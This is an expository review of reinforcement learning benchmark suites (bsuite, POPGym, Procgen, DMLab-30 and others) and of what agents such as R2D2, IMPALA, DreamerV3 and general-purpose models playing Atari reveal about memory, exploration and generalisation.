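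Osband and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes at lengths from 1 to 100. A run passes if the agent's average shortfall from perfect play is less than 75% of a random player's. Perfect play averages 1 and random play averages 0, so the agent must answer correctly more than 62.5% of the time, including the episodes in which it is still learning.

DQN learned nothing when N was greater than 1. A2C, an agent with a recurrent network, did well up to 30 steps and was close to random beyond that. Osband and colleagues attributed the cut-off to the training procedure, which adjusted the network by working back from each result through at most 30 steps, so in longer episodes it never connected the reward with the signal. Testing at only one length would have suggested that A2C had either a good memory (at 20 steps) or none (at 40).

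### Exploration with nothing hidden

Testing exploration doesn't require three dimensions or hidden information. In bsuite's "deep sea" experiment, the agent starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It always sees which square it is on. Which of its two actions moves it right varies by square but stays the same across episodes. Each move right reduces its reward by 0.01/N, and moving left has no penalty. If the agent goes right on every step, it earns a bonus of 1.

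Because of the small penalty, an agent that has never found the bonus learns to go left. Random play finds the bonus with probability 2^(−N) per episode. At N = 20, that is about once in a million episodes, so random play has roughly a 1% chance of finding it within 10,000 episodes. At N = 50, the largest size in the experiment, it is about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

Yet the agent can reach only 1,275 different squares on the largest grid. If it heads for squares it has rarely visited, it can find the route in a manageable number of episodes. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on large grids. It keeps several estimates of each action's value and follows one of them for a whole episode, which makes its exploration consistent from step to step, unlike DQN's occasional random moves.

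According to *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), bsuite has 468 task variations, 62 of which test exploration. The paper's agent solved the deep sea task on a 30 by 30 grid, where random play succeeds about once in a billion episodes.

Osband and colleagues suggest using bsuite the way programmers use unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. If a researcher adds a new exploration method to a large agent and its score on a difficult game doesn't improve, the method may not work, or something other than exploration may have limited the score. Testing the method on deep sea can help the researcher tell which, at little cost. In August 2019, running DQN on the whole of bsuite cost less than $6.

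### POPGym and its memory tasks

Only two of bsuite's environments hide information, by the count of Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023), in *POPGym*. They built a suite of 15 environments that all do. Each has at least three levels of difficulty, and some belong to more than one of these five groups:

- **Diagnostic:** in Repeat Previous, the agent sees one of four values at each step and must name the value it saw a fixed number of steps earlier. In Repeat First, it must keep naming the first value.
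- **Control:** the agent balances a pole on a moving cart without being able to see their positions, only how fast they are changing.
- **Noisy:** random errors affect what the agent sees, or luck affects the results of its actions, so it has to combine many observations.
- **Game:** examples include Battleship, Minesweeper and Concentration, the card game in which players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs.
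- **Navigation:** the agent explores or escapes from a new flat maze in each episode, seeing only the adjacent squares.

Morad and colleagues avoided rendered 3D scenes mainly because they require so much computation. They noted that training a single agent on a popular 3D benchmark can take hundreds of billions of steps, or several weeks on a graphics processor. POPGym's observations are short lists of numbers, and its environments run at between 20,000 and 470,000 steps a second on a 2020 laptop. DeepMind Lab ran at about 1,000 steps a second with a graphics card. Morad and colleagues also objected that most 3D tests involve navigation, which is only one use of memory.

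The comparison covered 13 networks, including two without memory. All were trained with PPO, and each memory could hold 256 numbers. Each network had three runs at each difficulty level, and most runs lasted 15 million steps. A run's score is the highest average reward the agent reached at any point in training, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows eight of the networks.

| Network | All tasks | Without the mazes |
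|---|---|---|
| GRU, a simplified LSTM | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| IndRNN, a recurrent network built for long delays | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network, a recurrent design from 1990 | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Stack of the last four observations | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| FART, a fast type of transformer | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| No memory | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| S4D, a state space model | −0.180 | −0.119 |

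The GRU ranked first, and older recurrent networks generally beat newer designs, but the order varies by task. The next table adds the LMU, a network that keeps a compressed record of recent steps, here the last 64.

| Task | GRU | LMU | Stack of four | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Previous, easy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.320 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | −0.315 | 0.789 | −0.484 | −0.486 |
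| Repeat First, hard | 0.940 | −0.406 | −0.448 | −0.355 |

Repeat Previous is a POPGym task with no graphics and no spatial layout. On its easy version, where guessing among four values earns about −0.5, all three networks with access to the past got perfect scores and the one without did badly. This is the clearest evidence in POPGym that hidden information alone can create a need for memory.

The other two rows show that memory involves more than one ability. The GRU was good at keeping one item for a long time but poor at maintaining a list that changes at every step, and the LMU showed the opposite pattern. The GRU's overall average would be a poor reason to choose it for a task like Repeat Previous.

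Repeat First also has the copying loophole Ni and colleagues pointed out. Morad and colleagues include the agent's previous action in its observations, which may be why the network without memory averaged 0.489 on the easy version. Copying doesn't work in Repeat Previous because the right answer keeps changing.

### When an agent without memory wins

The network without memory had the highest score on almost all the maze tasks. On the hard version of the exploration maze, it scored 0.858 and the LSTM scored −0.206. Morad and colleagues had expected something like this, because an agent that keeps following the wall will eventually cover all of a loop-free maze. In a maze with loops, the randomness in its policy can free it when it starts going in circles. They also cite a 1978 proof that an agent can fully explore any maze while remembering at most two past locations.

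They conclude that earlier research may have misinterpreted navigation tests, because a new network could have beaten its rivals by having more adjustable parameters rather than a better memory. That criticism is fair for mazes where the agent only has to find the exit or visit every square. It applies much less to Memory Maze or DeepMind Lab's random mazes, which reward the agent for returning quickly to places it has already found. An agent that follows the wall will get back to a known object, but usually by a long route.

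Battleship had a different shortcut. A network that had no memory but received the current step number scored −0.226 on the easy version, the best of all 13, while the GRU scored −0.320. An agent that knows it is on turn 17 can fire at the 17th square on a fixed list, so it never has to remember where it has already fired. Morad and colleagues recommend including such a network in every memory comparison, since knowing the step number can sometimes partly replace memory.

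Morad and colleagues' ranking applies to these 13 networks trained in this way, and may not hold for the same designs elsewhere. On the hardest version of Concentration, all 13 scored between −0.85 and −0.82. Remembering cards helps in that game, so the networks probably failed to learn how to use their memories. Morad and colleagues suspect that PPO caused similar results in other games, but they lacked the computing power to repeat the study with another learning algorithm. They had also chosen the training settings by trial and error on just two games, Repeat First and Repeat Previous.

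### MiniGrid and NetHack

MiniGrid is a popular toolkit for building two-dimensional grid worlds. The agent occupies one square, faces one of four directions and sees only some of the nearby squares. Walls can therefore hide objects, and objects can leave view when the agent turns, much as in DeepMind Lab, but the agent doesn't have to interpret a detailed picture.

Tao and colleagues made flat versions of DeepMind Lab's mazes in MiniGrid, with the start and goal in random places. On two of the mazes, three kinds of agent with memory all outscored one without, but scored lower than an agent that received more information about the state. The opposite happened in POPGym's mazes. Differences in layout and in what the agent sees from each square may explain this, but no experiment has compared the two sets of mazes directly.

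Tao and colleagues left the third maze out of their benchmark because it was too difficult. The agent had to work out where it was and explore for a long time before earning any reward. Making a maze two-dimensional makes it easier to see, but a low score may still reflect poor exploration rather than poor memory.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows how demanding a flat world can be. It draws walls, monsters and treasure as text characters. The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, turns the game into a test for learning agents. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) describes it as one of the most challenging single environments in reinforcement learning, with very long episodes and a lot of hidden information. The game builds a new dungeon each time. To win, a player must descend through dozens of levels, find an amulet and carry it back out, and a single death ends the game. A player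 who wastes food or a useful item early may need it thousands of moves later, so planning and careful exploration matter a great deal.

NetHack still shows the parts of the current level that the player has already seen, which reduces the need to memorise the map.

NetHack's developers made it for human players, so it has the independence from AI researchers that Bellemare and colleagues wanted from commercial games. But as with those games, a low score could have many causes. MiniHack, a later toolkit, lets researchers build smaller tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules, though they have to decide for themselves what to test.

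### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The newest small tests are better at isolating the effect of hidden information. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) provides each game in two versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it, both using pixel images of the same size. If an agent does well on the first and badly on the second, poor vision is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers can also switch between versions mid-episode.

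The paper also classifies the partially observed games by how much of the past a player needs. In some, a fixed number of recent steps is enough, so frame stacking works. In others, the amount grows with episode length, so no fixed stack is long enough. People averaged 0.33 out of 1 on the partially observed versions, with scores on individual games ranging from 0 to 0.97. Some of the games are therefore very hard for humans despite their simple pictures. The games run about 10,000 times as fast as Atari games on an ordinary processor.

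Tao and colleagues (2025) began by listing eight ways an environment can hide information, including noise, objects that block the view, uncertainty about the agent's own position, and opponents with unknown strategies. One of their tests alters Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, by cropping the player's inventory out of the picture, so the agent must remember what it is carrying. In RockSample, a classic planning problem, the agent must decide which rocks are worth collecting, using a sensor that is less reliable at a distance.

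On every task in the suite, two recurrent agents and one transformer agent did better than an agent without memory, but none reached the reference score for an agent with more information. These tasks can therefore still distinguish a better memory from a worse one. In 2026, Agentick added four more memory tasks, which form one of the six groups in its 37-task suite.

### A survey of environments

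Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, tried to map the whole field. They searched an index of research papers for work on reinforcement learning published between 2013 and 2025, and kept those with enough citations for their age. A paper from 2013–2016 needed at least 80, and one from 2024–2025 needed eight. Keyword filters then removed papers mainly about algorithms, leaving 2,183.

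The researchers labelled just over 200 of the most influential papers by hand. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label the rest and checked a 5% sample. They justify the choice of model partly by its 85% score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, but that score is weak evidence that the model can judge which abilities an environment requires.

On observability, the survey separates environments with perfect information, such as Go, from those with imperfect information. The second group includes MiniGrid as well as ViZDoom and Memory Maze, so flat and 3D worlds appear side by side. On abilities, it uses eight categories:

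- control and manipulation
- strategy and game play
- planning and search
- deduction and inference
- numerical computation
- structural analysis and evaluation
- induction and generalisation
- memory and retrieval

Excluding environments for language models, game applications fell from 12.6% of the total in 2015–2019 to 3.0% from 2020 onwards, and robotics fell from 30.4% to 15.9%. Optimisation problems, such as managing supply chains and power grids, now make up 48.6%. Luo and colleagues also find that strategy and game play has become a smaller part of what environments require, while planning and structural analysis have grown.

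The survey is less useful for finding neglected abilities. Exploration is not one of its eight categories, and it lists navigation as an application instead of an ability, so readers can't tell from its labels whether tests of either are scarce. Its examples of memory environments include Memory Maze, but also tasks built around text and tools, such as WebShop, where an agent shops online. It lists NetHack under generalisation, although the game also demands planning and memory.

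A label is also a judgement about what an environment seems to need, and only a comparison with a restricted agent, such as one without memory, can show whether the judgement is right. An agent without memory did best on most of POPGym's mazes, even though they hide most of their layout and a reader would reasonably label them as memory tasks.

### How far small tests carry over

Small tasks work well for finding the cause of an agent's behavior. They showed that A2C's memory ended at 30 steps, and why, and they revealed the shortcut in mazes. Finding either in a large 3D world would have taken far more computation and left more competing explanations.

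The results may not carry over to larger worlds. S4D, a state space model, had done very well on supervised learning tasks, where a network learns from labelled examples, including one with sequences of 16,000 steps. It came last in POPGym, and Morad and colleagues report that its training was unstable and often crashed. Yet R2I, which uses a different state space model, later beat the human score on three of Memory Maze's four sizes. This shows that a ranking of network types from one small suite is a poor guide to what will work elsewhere. It doesn't show that POPGym measured S4D wrongly, because the two agents also learn in very different ways.

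Vision is the most obvious ability that small tasks leave out. An agent that can remember a number may still fail to recognise a red door from an unusual angle, and then it has nothing useful to remember. Flat tasks do test how an agent decides where to look. The agent chooses which cards to turn over in Concentration, which way to face in MiniGrid and which rocks to check in RockSample. 3D worlds make this choice harder by offering many more places to look.

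Suites of small tasks also differ in which abilities their designers chose to test. Exploration is a main category in bsuite but not in POPGym or Agentick. POPGym includes Autoencode, which tests how well an agent can store and recall information by having it reproduce a shuffled sequence of cards. Tao and colleagues deliberately leave out such tasks because they think these test only memory length, not the kinds of hidden information that interest them. An agent could lead one suite and do poorly on another simply because the designers disagreed about which abilities matter.

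Osband and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They don't claim that bsuite covers even most of the important issues, and they present it as a supplement to large challenges. A small test is most informative when a researcher runs it on the same agent that will face the larger task. If that agent can't retain one bit for 40 steps in bsuite, it is unlikely to remember the layout of a maze for several minutes. If it passes, the researcher has ruled out one explanation for a low score in the maze, but still has to check the agent's vision, exploration and training time.

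## The same agent on different suites

The most direct way to see how much a suite affects results is to keep the agent the same and change only the suite.

Most comparisons of this kind pair Atari-57, the 57 games in common use, with DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) introduced. The tasks include mazes, outdoor terrain, written instructions, laser tag and tests borrowed from psychology. *IMPALA* summarises the results with the mean of the capped human-normalised scores.

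### R2D2 and its memory

R2D2 is a recurrent descendant of DQN. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) ran it on both suites with the same network design and settings.

Recurrent networks are awkward to train with experience replay. A recurrent network's action at step 400 depends on the internal state it has built up since step 1, but replay trains it on short stretches from the middle of old episodes. Earlier agents, such as DRQN, usually began each stretch with a blank state. If the agent saw the goal at step 350 and the stretch begins at step 400, the state holds no trace of the goal, and the network learns to act without that information.

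R2D2 uses two devices to deal with this:

1. While playing, the agent stores its experience in overlapping sequences, and saves the LSTM's internal state with each one. Training starts from the saved state instead of a blank one.
2. The saved state comes from an older version of the network, so it may no longer mean the same thing to the current one. The current network therefore runs through the first part of the sequence without learning from it, which brings the internal state up to date. Only then does it learn from the rest. This warm-up stretch is called burn-in.

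R2D2 beat the human reference on 52 of the 57 Atari games, more than any agent before it, and quadrupled the previous best score for the suite. On DMLab-30, it only matched the best earlier result, although a recurrent agent might be expected to stand out more in first-person tasks, where much more is out of sight. The reason may be that IMPALA, its main rival on DMLab-30, already had an LSTM, whereas the best earlier Atari agent had no recurrent network.

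Kapturowski and colleagues also trained the agent without its LSTM to test what the memory contributed. Its Atari scores dropped substantially, even on Breakout, which has no obvious need for memory.

Training the LSTM from a blank state instead of a saved one made little difference in Ms. Pac-Man. In a DMLab-30 water maze, where the agent must find a hidden platform and then return to it, the agent did better when trained from saved states.

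Finally, they shortened the memory of trained agents so that each action could depend on only the last few steps. Scores fell gradually in both Ms. Pac-Man and the water maze as the number of steps shrank. They fell faster for agents trained from saved states, which had evidently come to rely more on memory.

The shortened-memory test shows that the agent used its memory in Ms. Pac-Man, but not that the game requires memory. Retraining without the LSTM is a fairer test of whether it does, and the result means that recurrence helped on Atari.

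This complicates but doesn't overturn the view that four stacked screens are enough. Some Atari games may have a memory gap that DRQN was too weak to reveal. Alternatively, training a recurrent network may help it form a better internal description of the screen, as Kapturowski and colleagues suggest for games like Breakout. Tao and colleagues' results with simulated robots also suggest that recurrence can help for reasons other than memory. Giving both versions of R2D2 the console's full state could separate the two explanations, because any advantage the LSTM still had could not come from filling in missing information.

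### IMPALA: one network for many tasks

IMPALA was built for speed. It runs many copies of the environment at once and sends their experience to a central learner, which keeps updating the policy while they run. The experience therefore comes from a slightly outdated policy, and IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace. V-trace weights each step by the probability of the chosen action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, capped at 1. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the weight is 0.2.

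The correction helped more on some tasks than on others. In tests on single DeepMind Lab tasks, V-trace raised the average score from 29.1 to 32.9 on a puzzle with keys and doors, and from 94.9 to 229.2 in a small maze. A researcher who tested only the puzzle would have thought V-trace was a minor improvement.

Espeholt and colleagues used an LSTM on DMLab-30 but a network without memory on Atari, where the agent received the last four screens. The comparison therefore isn't quite between identical agents. On each suite, they trained separate networks for each task and also a single network for all the tasks together:

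| | DMLab-30, capped mean | Atari-57, uncapped mean |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 44.5% | 957.6% |
| One network for all tasks | 49.4% | 176.9% |

The single network did better on DMLab-30 and far worse on Atari. The 30 first-person tasks share controls and have similar views, so what the network learns about walking through one maze helps in another. Atari games look different from each other and have different rules.

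The single network's advantage on DMLab-30 is less certain than its disadvantage on Atari. The single network in the table had its settings adjusted automatically during training, but the separate networks did not. Without this adjustment, it scored 46.5%, only two points more than the separate networks.

Sharing one network also helped on a few Atari games. The shared network averaged 2,744 on Frostbite, compared with 318 for the network trained on that game alone, and 971 on Enduro, compared with 0. It averaged 21.4 on Freeway, also compared with 0, but holding the joystick up earns about as much. On Space Invaders, however, it scored 200 points, while the specialised network scored 43,596.

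An average over DMLab-30 hides just as much. I compare the single network with a human on four of its tasks, using the same formula as for Atari:

| Task | Single network, % of human |
|---|---|
| Finding goals, small mazes | 94 |
| Finding goals, large mazes | 64 |
| Comparing two patterns shown one after the other | 0 |
| Finding a shape among others on one screen | 0 |

The agent scored zero on both the pattern comparison, which requires memory, and the visual search, where everything it needs is on the screen. Both failures may therefore have a cause other than memory, perhaps the unusual way of giving an answer.

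### Procgen and levels the agent has never seen

IMPALA and R2D2 were trained and tested on the same levels of the same Atari games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) separated training levels from test levels. Their game CoinRun is a 2D platform game in which the agent runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the end. CoinRun generates its levels procedurally, so they could vary the number of training levels while keeping the rules and the amount of training the same.

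The table gives the percentage of levels solved, first on the training levels and then on unseen ones. The CoinRun agents used either DQN's small network or IMPALA's deeper one. The last column is for RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 grid of squares around it. That agent used IMPALA's network with an LSTM added.

| Training levels | CoinRun, DQN's network | CoinRun, IMPALA's network | RandomMazes |
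|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, the IMPALA and DQN networks both solved nearly all the levels they had practised but failed a third of the new ones, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either. With a more varied set of 4,000 training levels, IMPALA's network solved 96% of new levels and DQN's solved 78%.

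Far more levels were needed to close the gap in the mazes. It was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and had almost disappeared with 64,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the need to remember makes generalising harder. This is plausible, but they didn't train an agent without memory on the mazes, and in POPGym an agent without memory did best in most mazes. The two games also differ in many other ways.

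In CoinRun, randomly replacing some of the agent's actions during training improved its results on new levels more than the standard remedies for overfitting did. But Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent memorisation, so adding randomness to a fixed game is a poor substitute for new levels.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 2D games, several of them modelled on Atari games. They trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Because such large experiments take a lot of compute, the standard test uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps, or 200 levels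 and 25 million steps in an easier version. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), which follows the same protocol, describes significant gaps for PPO in all 16 games.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated ordinary Atari training by giving the agent the same levels in the same order and advancing it each time it completed one. In most games, it became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When they then put the levels in random order, the agent had learned almost nothing that worked on new levels, so its progress through the fixed sequence had not reflected general skill at the game.

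The same game can test generalisation when its levels vary and exploration when the agent trains on just one hard level. In eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on a single difficult level. Its average score was zero after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward. With many levels, some were easy enough for the agent to start learning.

Procgen's standard mode tests memory very little, by design. Agents that saw a single frame, saw a stack of four frames or used an LSTM scored about the same in most games. The LSTM helped in Jumper, where the agent searches for a carrot in a large world and sees only part of that world at a time, but it made training unstable in Leaper and Ninja. Several games have a memory mode, with larger worlds and, in some cases, a narrower view.

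### DreamerV3: the same settings everywhere

DreamerV3 has run on more suites than either R2D2 or IMPALA. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari, Procgen, DeepMind Lab and Minecraft, with a separate training run for each task. The agent improves its policy in imagined futures of 16 steps.

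Settings that work well on one suite can do harm on another, and several parts of DreamerV3 exist to deal with this. Rewards are one example. DQN treats every gain as +1, whereas DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. The larger reward remains larger, but not so large that it upsets the training.

Images cause a similar conflict. A 3D scene contains a lot of detail that doesn't affect what the agent should do, so the model benefits from strong pressure to ignore it. In a flat game with a still background, the ball may be only a few pixels, and the same pressure could make the model ignore it. Hafner and colleagues found that earlier versions needed a different amount of pressure for each kind of image. DreamerV3 applies only a little, and stops once the model's predictions are good enough. An older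 agent tuned for one kind of image could therefore do badly on the other for reasons unrelated to memory or planning.

DreamerV3's standing was high on every suite, though not by the same margin:

| Suite | Result |
|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | Ahead of MuZero and Rainbow |
| Procgen | Level with the best specialised agent, ahead of Rainbow |
| DMLab-30 | Ahead of IMPALA and R2D2, with about a tenth of their experience |
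| Minecraft | The only agent in the comparison to find diamonds |

The diamond task requires a long series of steps, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe, in a world that changes every episode. DreamerV3's success is a strong result for exploration with rare rewards, but the agent took about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, according to Scientific American (2025), while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes.

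An agent that does well across these suites can still be weak in particular abilities. DreamerV3 scored 0 on Freeway after 100,000 steps, and R2I's designers replaced DreamerV3's recurrent network to get better results in Memory Maze. Ranking first on DMLab-30 therefore doesn't rule out that an agent's memory could be much better.

The successor, Dreamer 4, is less useful for comparing suites because *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) concentrates on Minecraft. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in that game after learning only from recorded play.

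### What else changes with the suite

Moving the same agent to a new suite usually changes its input images, the scoring scale and the training budget. The table shows common choices for three suites.

| | Atari-57 | DMLab-30 | Procgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 84 by 84, grey | 96 by 72, colour | 64 by 64, colour |
| Score of 0% | Random play | Random play | An agent trained without seeing the screen |
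| Score of 100% | One games tester | Human score for each task | The highest practical score |
| Usual average | Median or mean, no cap | Mean, capped at 100% | Mean |

IMPALA scored 49% on DMLab-30 and 958% on Atari, but the two figures can't be compared directly because only the first is capped. Procgen has no human reference. Its zero point is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. This is stricter than random play because the agent may still learn a useful habit, such as always running right. In CoinRun, such an agent earned half the maximum reward.

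Training budgets vary even more. R2D2 had far more experience than agents limited to 200 million frames, and DreamerV3 beat R2D2 on DMLab-30 with much less experience. Castro cites work showing that training length alone can change how algorithms rank on Atari. If agents train longer on one suite than on another, the extra training may explain a change in their ranking.

Tuning history can produce the same effect. IMPALA's Atari agents used settings tuned with an older algorithm, A3C, on six Atari games, while researchers searched for new settings on DMLab-30. On Procgen, Rainbow learned nothing useful with its default settings. Cobbe and colleagues got it working by averaging its updates over eight parallel workers. It then beat PPO in several games, though PPO was much more consistent across the suite.

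Castro gives an Atari example in which tuning reversed the result. An agent called SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow after 100,000 steps, until other researchers tuned Rainbow for that many steps and found it considerably stronger. The choice of software can also have a large effect on scores, because two popular libraries end an episode by default whenever the agent loses a life and two others don't.

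### Do the rankings change?

Results on one suite sometimes reverse on another. The clearest example is from IMPALA, where one network shared across all tasks beat separate networks for each task on DMLab-30 but lost heavily to them on Atari. Similarly, the small network from DQN was the standard choice for Atari for years, but it almost completely failed to learn Procgen's varied levels, while larger versions of IMPALA's network kept improving.

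Other rankings stay the same across suites. IMPALA beat A3C on both, scoring 49% to 24% on DMLab-30 and 958% to 504% on Atari with deep networks. DreamerV3 was at or near the top on all four suites in the table. A better learning method can raise scores on almost any suite, so high scores on several may reflect good general training more than any one of the abilities the suites are supposed to test.

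There is good evidence from several studies with different agents that the suite affects how agents compare. The evidence about why is weaker, because few of these studies kept the images, training budget and tuning effort equal, and almost none changed only the need for memory or navigation. The CoinRun experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison because it changed only the number of levels, but it isolates generalisation rather than memory or navigation. Recurrence helped on both Atari and DMLab-30 in the R2D2 tests, which are the most informative about memory.

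## General-purpose models playing games they were not trained on

R2D2, IMPALA and DreamerV3 all learned by playing the games they were tested on. Researchers now also have general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini play games without first training them in those games. These models learned mostly from text and images. A language model takes in text, and a vision-language model can also take in images. Both need a harness to play a game. The harness is software that turns each screen into images or text and sends the model's chosen actions back to the game. It may also supply notes, tools and time to reason before acting.

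A general-purpose model's score depends on different abilities from DQN's. DQN had to learn over millions of frames that keeping the paddle under the ball earns points in Breakout. A general-purpose model was probably trained on text about Breakout, and the harness usually supplies the rules, so the model has little left to discover by playing. But DQN's training fitted its network to Breakout's images, whereas a general-purpose model has to interpret them with the vision it already has. It may also take several seconds to respond, which is longer than the ball takes to cross the screen.

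The score gap still applies, but to the model and harness together. If the harness draws a map, a model that can't remember a route may still find its way, and researchers can't tell from the score whether the model remembered the route or used the map. They can find out by removing the map and keeping everything else the same. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of six popular games built for this kind of comparison, with perception, memory and reasoning modules that researchers can switch on and off.

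### Thirty seconds of Atari

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 20 Atari games. Eleven are shooters, such as Assault and Beam Rider, and the rest include Boxing, Breakout, Freeway and Pac-Man. The researchers chose games that require judging motion and that a person could understand from the rules and a 30-second clip. The second condition ruled out games with obscure scoring or sparse feedback, including Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall!, which are the main exploration tests for trained agents.

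A turn works like this:

1. The harness sends the model the rules, the meaning of each action, some clips from earlier in the run and the current screen.
2. The model writes a short thought and a list of one to ten actions.
3. The game carries out the list, with each action lasting a tenth of a second, and then pauses until the model answers again.

Because the game pauses while the model reasons, the score doesn't show whether the model could play at normal speed. In Assault, an enemy shot can hit the player about a fifth of a second after it appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 140 queries per run, or roughly two actions per query, and wrote about 615 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning each time. At 200 tokens a second, it would need about three seconds to reason about a fifth of a second of play.

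Every run lasts exactly 30 seconds of game time, and the game restarts if the model loses its last life. Under the usual rule, a run ends when the player has no lives left, so a cautious model gets more time to score. In an earlier trial, Fu and colleagues added a warning about avoiding bombs to the prompt for Phoenix, a space shooter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 177.9 to 195.4. That rise could easily be due to chance, since a comparable average over 30 runs had a standard error of about 20 points. A stronger argument for the fixed length is that scores vary less between runs. In Demon Attack, the standard deviation fell from 36.3 to 13.7, although the average score also fell, from 70 to 41.

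The short run also limits what the games can test. A model never has to remember anything or plan ahead for more than 30 seconds, whereas Skiing gives its only reward at the end of the course.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play was near the bottom. Fu and colleagues also ran agents that were each trained on a single game with a version of PPO. These agents were available for 16 of the games and ranked first on 14. The nine models were not the newest when the study appeared, so these ranks are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

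Random play is also a weak baseline. In Freeway, for instance, holding the joystick up earns about three quarters of the human score. A model that knows the chicken has to go up could do fairly well while misreading the traffic. Comparing each model's score with the best score from holding a single action would show how much its vision adds.

Sticky actions were off, so in principle a fixed list of 300 actions could match any model's score. But a model that keeps no information from earlier runs can't search for such a list the way the Brute did. Determinism is therefore much less of a problem here than it was for trained agents.

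### What goes wrong when the models play

To find out why the models lost points, Fu and colleagues wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about short sequences of screens from real runs. Each question was about which objects were visible or where they were, which way something was moving, or what the best next action was. Each model answered every question five times.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Objects and positions | Motion | Next action |
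|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (off) | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Only the first four models played the games. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, to judge their play. It scored 93% on questions about motion, 19 points above the best of the four, which suggests that this weakness is disappearing quickly, though answering questions about motion is easier than acting on it in a game.

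DQN learned to infer motion from its four stacked screens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's harness gave it more than that, supplying the three most recent turns, or about 0.6 seconds of play on average. Yet in one turn of Breakout, the model said the ball was moving down and to the right when the screens showed it moving down and to the left, and then moved the paddle right five times. Breakout here tests whether a model can read motion from pictures, whereas with DQN it tested whether an agent could learn a policy from rewards.

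GPT-5.6 Sol examined 300 randomly chosen turns by three of the models and identified a failure in 106. It attributed 41 to errors about motion or where an object was heading, 27 to poor decisions or control, 19 to mistakes about positions and 15 to misread objects. Only three concerned exploration and one concerned the rules, as we would expect when the prompt explains how to play. These proportions are rough, because the sample had only five turns from one run of each game and GPT-5.6 Sol can misread a screen too.

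Some failures came from the history that the harness included in the prompt. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 said a blue car was still to the chicken's right after the car had crossed to the left. The description matched older screens in the same prompt. Fu and colleagues retested 28 cases in which a model had got a position wrong, once with the full history and once with only the current screen. Errors remained in 39% of cases with the history and 11% without it.

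Old text caused a similar problem. The harness added a line of text whenever an action changed the score or cost a life. In Assault, GPT-5.4 Mini treated an earlier notice of a positive score as evidence that its recent shots were hitting, and kept firing straight up after the target had moved aside. Fu and colleagues call it overreliance on text history when a model follows an old message that conflicts with the current screen. This accounted for 15 of 67 failures by two weaker models and 2 of 41 by two stronger ones.

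The same text feedback can also raise scores. After the player loses a ball in Breakout, no new ball appears until the player presses start. Without text feedback, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes never served again. Its average Breakout score was 1.5 without feedback and 2.3 with it, and its Fishing Derby score rose from −11.8 to −9.0. Its scores on the other two games tested did not change significantly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change on any of the four. The weaker model had been relying on the harness's text to detect events that the stronger one could detect from the screen.

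Giving the models their whole history did not usually help either, in a comparison of three Gemini models on three games. The standard harness keeps the last three turns and the last three clips in which the score changed or the player lost a life. An alternative version keeps the full record of the run in the prompt, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. In Breakout, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the full record chose to do nothing in 49% of its turns in the second half of a run, compared with 0.7% under the standard harness. An agent trained on the game would learn which parts of its history to ignore, but these models had no such practice.

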